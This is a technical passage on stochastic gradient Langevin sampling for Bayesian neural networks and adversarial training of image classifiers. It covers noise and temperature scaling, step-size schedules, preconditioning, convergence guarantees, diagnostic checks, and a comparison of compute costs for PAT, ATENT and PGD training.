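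θ ← θ − r∇(mean loss) + s · z

Setting s² = 2r makes the chain sample the likelihood at temperature N (50,000 in the MNIST test) instead of 1, because the score is the total loss divided by N. The whole dataset therefore carries only as much weight as one average example. If the code also divides the gradient of the log prior by N, the entire posterior has temperature N; otherwise the prior dominates.

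The correct step size on the log posterior is α = r/N, so the noise should satisfy

s² = 2rτ / N

In the MNIST test, where r was 0.01, using s² = 2r instead would make the noise too large by a factor of √N, or 224.

Momentum also changes the required noise variance. Gallego Alcalá describes MNIST training with momentum 0.5, so half of each move carries over to the next. With momentum m, noise added to the velocity should have variance 2(1 − m)rτ/N. Omitting the factor 1 − m doubles the temperature at m = 0.5 and raises it tenfold at m = 0.9.

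Minibatch sampling also adds noise. If one example's gradient for a given parameter has variance σ², a batch of n examples raises that parameter's temperature τ by about rNσ²/(2n), which is 7.8σ² in the MNIST setting. Even when the injected noise is set correctly for τ = 1, a parameter with σ = 0.36 has τ = 2, while one with a much smaller σ stays close to 1.

The correct scaling also shows how long a chain may need to run. If the data do not constrain a weight, only its prior matters. With a standard normal prior and α = r/N = 0.0000002, such a weight's dependence on its starting value falls by a factor of e every 5 million steps, or about 3,200 passes through the data. Momentum of 0.5 would halve this. The MNIST test ran for five passes. A narrower prior with variance 1/784 would cut the 3,200 passes to about four, so the required burn-in depends heavily on the prior. Neither description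 of the MNIST test states a burn-in or the number of parameter samples.

### Why a posterior may need cooling

Even the correct posterior temperature can give poor predictions. Near a quadratic minimum, sampling at temperature τ raises the total loss plus the prior penalty by an average of τ/2 per parameter. The MNIST network in the 2020 paper has 784 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, for a total of 39,760 parameters. At τ = 1, the average rise is 19,880, which could add as much as 0.40 to the loss per training image, a large increase for a network with 99% accuracy. The actual increase in loss depends on how many parameters the data constrain, because the rest of the rise is in the prior penalty.

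A posterior with a temperature below 1 is a cold posterior. Cooling the likelihood to temperature τ is equivalent to counting every training example 1/τ times. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found that cold posteriors predicted significantly better than the posterior at τ = 1. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found little need for cooling and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, training on altered copies of each image.

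Counting both the clean and the attacked version of each training example in full during adversarial training acts much like a temperature of one half. A stated temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the weights on the two versions. Validation accuracy can justify a lower temperature, but the spread of the samples then no longer measures posterior uncertainty.

### Decaying, constant and cyclical steps

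The classical conditions for decaying steps are

Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

If the first sum were finite, the chain might stop before it reached the important regions. The second condition keeps the accumulated variance of the minibatch noise finite. Welling and Teh use the polynomial schedule

αₜ = a(b + t)^(−p), with p above 0.5 and at most 1

where a sets the scale and b delays the decay. With b = 1,000 and p = 0.55, the step size falls by a factor of about 45 over a million steps. With p = 1 it falls by a factor of 1,000, and the second million steps add only a tenth as much to the sum of step sizes as the first million. The schedule meets the condition, but the chain has almost stopped.

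Teh and colleagues found that p = 1/3 asymptotically minimises the mean squared error of their step-weighted averages. The error then falls as K^(−2/3), compared with K^(−1) for ordinary MCMC. The sum of squared step sizes is infinite when p = 1/3, so the second classical condition, which requires a finite sum, is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

Gallego Alcalá gives the classical conditions and then suggests a small constant step in practice. A constant step leaves a permanent bias. For SGLD, Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error, apart from constants, by

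α² + 1/(Kα)

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the sampling error from a chain with K steps. The best α is proportional to K^(−1/3), so with eight times as many steps, the best step size halves and the bound falls to a quarter. Reducing α without increasing K can make the estimate worse. In the standard Gaussian example, about 19 steps are as useful as one independent draw for estimating the mean at a step size of 0.1, and about 199 steps at 0.01.

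In cyclical SGLD, which Gubri and colleagues used to sample surrogate networks, a common choice for the step size at a fraction u of the way through a cycle is

α = α₀ · (1 + cos(πu)) / 2

Three quarters of the way through a cycle, the step is 15% of its initial size. The noise must shrink with the step to keep the temperature constant. Saving the same number of samples in each cycle can still give regions the wrong weights, because the chain may not land in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

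### Rescaling individual parameters

A single step size works badly if some parameters are much more sensitive than others. Suppose the log posterior has curvature 1 in one parameter and 10,000 in another. The sampler is stable in the second only if the step size α is below 0.0002, so the first needs at least 5,000 steps for its dependence on the starting value to fall by a factor of e. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix D, which could shrink the step for only the sensitive parameter.

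The noise has to change too. In the general form that Gallego Alcalá takes from Ma and colleagues (2015), the update for a log density U is

θ ← θ + α(D∇U + Γ) + noise with covariance 2αD

where Γᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Dᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ corrects for changes in D as θ moves. (The thesis prints Γ with the opposite sign.) If D is constant, Γ is zero. A programmer who rescales the gradients, as the Adam optimiser does, but adds equal noise to every parameter gives each one a different temperature. A parameter whose gradient shrinks tenfold runs ten times as hot.

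Practical preconditioners often set D from recent gradient sizes, so D changes along the chain, and many implementations omit Γ. Without Γ, a one-dimensional chain whose D depends only on the current θ samples the target density divided by D. If D is ten times smaller in a steep region, the chain spends ten times too long there relative to elsewhere.

Gallego Alcalá also tests Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves particles with a preconditioned gradient and no noise, relying on repulsion to keep them apart. In a run with six particles and 200 steps on a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, SVGD estimated the standard deviations as 0.70 and 0.74. Adding matched noise gave 0.90 and 0.87, closer to the true value of 1.

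The thesis also proposes learning the sampler's settings. The method applies a few Langevin steps to draws from a simple distribution, differentiates through those steps and adjusts both the distribution and the step size to fit the posterior. In one example, a single Langevin step reduced the loss from 1.011 to 0.667 after 30 training iterations. The thesis tests the method on time-series models and image generation but does not use it for its adversarial training.

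### What convergence theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues cite Lamperski (2021) for the claim that their sampler converges to a Gibbs distribution. In *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-convex Learning*, Lamperski studies a chain that takes a gradient step, adds Gaussian noise and projects the result onto a bounded convex set. The allowed box S(x) is such a set, and the loss need not have a single peak. After K steps, the distance between the chain's distribution and its target is at most of order

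K^(−1/4) · √(log K)

The distance here is Wasserstein-1, the smallest average displacement that turns one distribution into the other. Halving the bound takes more than 16 times as many steps. When the chain is used as an optimiser, the number of steps that guarantees a near-best solution grows slightly faster than exponentially with the dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem does not justify choosing K = 10 or K = 100.

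ReLU networks have kinks, which violate the theorem's smoothness condition. The theorem also assumes unaltered gradients and projection at every step, but DALE uses the signs of the gradients, and ATENT's ℓ∞ version clips only once.

For ATENT's ℓ2 version, the guarantee of Jagatap and colleagues against drifting away takes effect only far from the data. With G for the largest slope of the loss, their constants ensure that the chain's drift points back towards the origin only beyond a distance of

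√( 4G²/c² + 2‖x‖² )

At c = 0.05 and G = 1, that distance is at least 40, while the opposite corners of the box of valid MNIST images are only 28 apart. The guarantee therefore does not cover the chain's behaviour among actual images.

The assumptions are harder to meet for parameters. In a tiny network whose output is the product of two weights, w₁w₂, the gradient of a squared loss grows with the cube of the weights, so its rate of change is unbounded. A sampler with a fixed step size that is stable near the solution can therefore diverge further out. With batch normalisation, the gradient can instead be too weak. Multiplying the weights before a normalised layer by a positive constant leaves the output almost unchanged, so the loss does not push large weights back towards zero. A prior can do so, but the sampler may still take impractically long to move between separate regions of low loss.

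### Checks for a sampler

A programmer can first replace the loss with a quadratic, for which the long-run variance is known exactly. If the quadratic has curvature κ, the variance should be τ/κ divided by 1 − ηκ/2. This test catches missing factors of N, noise with the wrong variance and momentum errors.

On the real network, the gradient gives another estimate of the temperature. For a chain without boundaries that has reached its target distribution, the average of

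θ · ∇( total loss − log prior ) / (number of parameters)

equals τ. A fresh minibatch can estimate the gradient, provided the code multiplies the mean loss by N. A value well above the intended temperature suggests that the steps are too large, that minibatch noise matters or that the chain is still moving downhill from its start. The check can miss errors that cancel across parameters, so it is worth computing separately for each layer.

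To test the step size, one can halve it, double the number of steps and adjust the noise to keep τ fixed. The distribution of losses should barely change. If it changes noticeably, either the original step size was too large or the run was so short that the samples still depend on the starting point and on chance.

Running several chains from different starting points helps to separate these cases. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and values near 1 indicate agreement. For neural networks, the statistic works better on losses and predicted probabilities than on individual weights, because networks with their hidden units in a different order can make identical predictions. Even when the chains agree, they may all have missed the same region.

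For adversarial training, the trainer should also repeat the run without noise (s = 0), keeping the same starts, step sizes and number of steps, and use several random seeds for each version. If accuracy under a strong attack stays the same, the noise is not responsible for the model's robustness.

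## Computing cost compared with gradient-descent training

Gradient passes, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the network, account for most of the computation in adversarial training. A Langevin step needs the same gradient as a PGD step, and adding the noise takes almost no extra computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is 3,072 random numbers, while one forward pass through a ResNet-18 takes more than half a billion multiplications. Sampling adds substantial computation when a method runs longer chains, several chains per input or several copies of the model.

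### Gradient passes per minibatch

Ordinary training takes one pass per minibatch. PGD training with K steps and training on one Langevin chain of K steps each take K + 1 passes, K to perturb the inputs and one to update θ. With M chains per input and a parameter gradient at the end of each, training takes M(K + 1) passes. Training P parameter particles, each on its own perturbations, multiplies the number of passes by P.

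| Training | Passes per minibatch | With K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | K + 1 | 11 |
| One Langevin chain per input | K + 1 | 11 |
| Five Langevin chains per input | 5(K + 1) | 55 |
| Five parameter particles, each with its own perturbations | 5(K + 1) | 55 |
| Five parameter particles that share perturbations | K + 5 | 15 |

In the last row, the chain attacks one randomly chosen particle, and all five particles train on the result. The perturbations will usually be weaker against the other four, but this method suits a defender who assumes the attacker knows only the distribution of models. If the chain instead attacks the average prediction of all five particles, each step needs five passes and the total is again 55.

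A single SGLD chain on θ needs no extra passes per minibatch, because it produces parameter samples as it runs. The total computation depends on the chain's length. On clean MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues used batches of 100, discarded the first 500 steps as burn-in, and then saved θ every 20 steps. Collecting 200 samples this way takes 4,500 steps, or nine epochs on the 50,000 training images. With a ten-step attack on every batch, those nine epochs would take as much computation as 99 epochs of ordinary training. A longer burn-in or wider spacing between samples would require more steps.

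The number of gradient passes is only a rough guide to running time, because the steps of one chain have to run in order, while separate chains can run in parallel. Ten chains of ten steps can finish sooner than one chain of 100 steps if the hardware has spare capacity, although they need more memory.

An attack step also takes less computation than a training step. At each layer, the backward computation has two parts of similar size: the gradient with respect to the layer's input and the gradient with respect to its weights. An attack needs only the input gradient. If a forward computation takes one unit, an attack step takes about two and a training step about three. Ten-step PGD training then takes 23 units per minibatch against three for ordinary training, which is 7.7 times as much instead of 11. The code achieves this reduction only if it skips the weight gradients during the attack.

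### The cost of ATENT's running average

ATENT updates θ using a running average of the losses along the chain, so it needs parameter gradients at K points. Computing them separately from the input gradients takes 2K passes, or 20 for K = 10. But the Langevin steps already require a pass at most of these points, and the same pass can compute both gradients, which reduces the total to K + 1.

The shared passes take more computation than attack steps because they include the weight gradients. In the finer units, ATENT needs about 32 per minibatch with sharing and 50 without, compared with 23 for PGD training. Memory use also depends on the implementation. Differentiating the average at the end of the chain requires storing the intermediate results of all K forward computations. Averaging the gradients along the way avoids this and needs only one extra array the size of θ.

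Jagatap and colleagues argue that ATENT matches the computational complexity of PGD training and TRADES because all three are nested iterative optimisations. Computation does grow with K at the same rate in all three, but ATENT could need more than twice as much. The last point has 90% of the weight in the average, so using only that point would remove the difference and probably change the training very little.

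### Reported running times

Zhang and colleagues report that PAT takes about seven minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10 with one NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card, so a full run of 100 epochs takes almost 12 hours. They do not say which of their two networks they timed and give no running time for the baselines.

PAT takes 101 passes per minibatch, compared with 11 for a ten-step PGD baseline. If time is proportional to passes, PGD training on the same network and card would take about 46 seconds per epoch, or an hour and a quarter in total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PAT requires more computation, which they attribute to starting each perturbation from noise.

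For ATENT, Jagatap and colleagues name the hardware, an 18-core Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA TITAN graphics card, but report no running times.

### Storage and prediction

Sampling only the perturbations produces a single trained network, which needs the same storage and computation per prediction as one trained with PGD. Sampling the parameters increases both for as long as the model is in use, because every saved sample takes as much space as a whole network and every prediction needs one forward pass per sample.

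Wang and colleagues usually averaged 200 samples. For their smaller MNIST network, which has 79,510 parameters, these samples take up about 64 megabytes, while 200 copies of WideResNet-34-10 would take up about 38 gigabytes.

In heavy use, prediction can take more computation than training. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD takes about as much computation as 115 million forward passes on single images. A model that averages 20 networks needs 19 more forward passes per prediction than a single network, so the extra computation exceeds that of the entire training run after about 6 million predictions. With 200 networks, this happens after about 580,000 predictions.

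Robustness tests also require more computation. A 40-step attack that uses ten posterior samples at each step, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues, takes 400 gradient passes per image. For 10,000 test images, that is as many gradient passes as 80 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

### Distilling the samples into a generator

Wang and colleagues train a generator to imitate the SGLD samples, then reduce storage by discarding the samples and drawing new classifiers from the generator. The offline version reduces storage only after the generator is trained, because it has to store all the samples first. The online version alternates between SGLD and generator training and keeps a buffer of samples.

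The generator is large because its last layer has a set of weights for every classifier parameter. With 20 hidden units per layer, it has 1.67 million parameters, as many as 21 stored classifiers. In a test of detecting images unlike the training data, it did as well as 50 SGLD samples when enough classifiers were drawn from it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold reduction in storage. The relative reduction grows with the number of samples because the generator's size is fixed. For a WideResNet-34-10, however, a generator of the same design would have about a billion parameters.

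They also fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussians to the samples. It needed 9.54 million parameters and kept 99.3% of the performance at detecting unusual images, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, while the generator kept 99.8%. The generator lost more in the attack-detection test, almost 8 points for FGSM attacks built on an SGLD sample.

The generator's shape may contribute to this loss. If its last layer is linear, as is usual, a generator with 100 hidden units can only produce parameter vectors in a 100-dimensional slice of the 79,510-dimensional space. That is enough for good classification accuracy, but an attack may exploit differences between networks that the slice leaves out.

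Distillation into a generator does not reduce the computation needed for prediction, because each generated classifier still needs its own forward pass. Generating a classifier also takes at least 20 times as much computation as running it on one image, so it makes sense to reuse each one on many images. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with that of Balan and colleagues (2015), who trained a single student network to imitate the averaged predictions. The student needs only one forward pass, but it does not show how much the samples disagree. It would also need its own robustness test, since it may not imitate the average well on attacked inputs.

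### Ways to use fewer passes

The simplest way to reduce computation is to shorten the chain. PAT's distance penalty removes 18% of the remaining distance from x at each step, so the influence of the random starting image falls below 1% after 24 steps. Unless the loss changes the dynamics a lot, most of the remaining 76 steps add little, and stopping after 24 would cut the computation to about a quarter. Starting near x would make some of those 24 steps unnecessary, but it would also remove the main source of variety in PAT's perturbations.

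Another option is to keep each chain between epochs, as Abram does. With one chain per image, this could reduce K to one or two and would take about 0.6 gigabytes of storage for CIFAR-10. The stored perturbations become outdated as θ changes during the epoch. With data augmentation, a perturbation fitted to one random crop or mirror image also won't line up with the next unless the program applies the same crop and flip to both.

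With several particles, the trainer can update only some of them on each minibatch. Updating one of five parameter particles at a time takes 11 passes per minibatch instead of 55, but each particle gets a fifth as many updates, so the saving disappears if every particle needs full training. This approach is more useful for perturbation particles, because an occasional update may be enough to keep them near regions of high loss.

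With a cyclical step size, five cycles of 20 epochs take a fifth as much computation as five separate runs of 100 epochs. Gubri and colleagues found that, for attacks on unseen models, ensembles of separately trained networks needed at least 2.51 times the computation of cyclical SGLD to reach the same success rate. Their comparison used surrogate models for an attacker, so it does not show how many passes a defender would save.

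Fine-tuning saves more computation. Jagatap and colleagues took a WideResNet-34-10 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained it with ATENT for 20 epochs. At K = 10 with shared passes, this takes as much computation as 220 ordinary epochs, compared with 836 for their full 76-epoch run. Accuracy under attack was 52.1%, about five points lower than after full training. They cite a similar accuracy, 51.7%, for a WideResNet-28-10 fine-tuned with PGD, so the saving does not depend on Langevin sampling.

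### Single-step and "free" training

Gradient-descent training also has versions that need less computation. Fast adversarial training (Wong et al., 2020) takes a single large attack step from a random starting point, which requires two passes per minibatch. Free adversarial training (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses each backward computation to update both the perturbation and θ. It repeats every minibatch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. The total number of passes is about the same as in ordinary training.

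Single-step training can collapse, as it did in seven of the eight runs by Zhang and colleagues. The exception, a WideResNet-50-2 on CIFAR-10, had a probabilistic robustness of 74.4% at noise scale 0.2. PAT reached 82.2% with the same network but used about 50 times as many passes as the single-step run. Ten-step PGD training reached 80.0% with 11 passes, so it is a safer choice than single-step training and still needs far less computation than PAT.

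Free training is close to a coupled Langevin method such as Abram, which updates the perturbation and θ together. Adding noise to both updates would turn free training into a sampler without extra passes, though using M particles per input would require M passes per update. However, the perturbation has little time to approach its target distribution before θ changes or the next minibatch arrives.

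### What else the same computation could buy

The published comparisons use less compute for PGD training than for PAT. With 101 passes per minibatch, a trainer could run PGD for 100 steps, use about nine random starts, or train on nine times as many images. Zhang and colleagues trained both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2, which needs about six times the arithmetic per pass, so their results allow a rough comparison with a larger network. The table shows percentages, with training compute relative to PGD training of the ResNet-18.

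| Dataset | Training and network | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ResNet-18 | 1 | 82.0 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, WideResNet-50-2 | About 6 | 76.5 | 46.5 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, ResNet-18 | About 9 | 82.4 | 32.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, ResNet-18 | 1 | 54.5 | 22.5 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, WideResNet-50-2 | About 6 | 49.6 | 24.0 | 59.0 |
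| CIFAR-100 | PAT, ResNet-18 | About 9 | 53.5 | 17.5 | 59.8 |

The larger network trained with PGD comes within a percentage point of PAT's probabilistic robustness on both datasets. It takes less computation to train and is much more accurate under attack, but it has lower clean accuracy and needs about six times as much computation for each prediction. If the probabilistic measure covers only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, its product with clean accuracy is still higher for PAT, at 66.5% compared with 61.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% compared with 29.2% on CIFAR-100.

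The larger network has lower clean accuracy than the ResNet-18 even after ordinary training, which suggests that the shared training settings do not suit it. A fairer test would tune each network separately and include PAT with shorter chains.

The CIFAR-10 comparison between ATENT and TRADES is closer to equal in computation, since the standard TRADES recipe also takes ten attack steps. However, Jagatap and colleagues used already trained networks for the baselines where they could, so they did not control the number of epochs or other training choices. ATENT's 0.6-point lead under PGD is too small to justify even a modest increase in computation.

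Once PGD is reasonably strong, extra attack steps or random starts probably do little to improve worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points ended at very similar losses, so the highest loss from nine runs would be only slightly higher than the loss from one. Longer training on the same images can also reduce robustness through overfitting. More data and larger networks have improved robustness more reliably, as the leading RobustBench models show.

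An ensemble of networks trained separately with PGD is a natural alternative to parameter sampling. Five such networks require 55 passes per minibatch at K = 10 and five forward computations per prediction, the same as five SGLD particles. A single network with five times the arithmetic per pass would also require the same computation for training and prediction. A single SGLD chain can take less computation to train than either the ensemble or the larger network, but its samples help only if they differ enough to improve the average, and prediction still requires one forward computation per sample.
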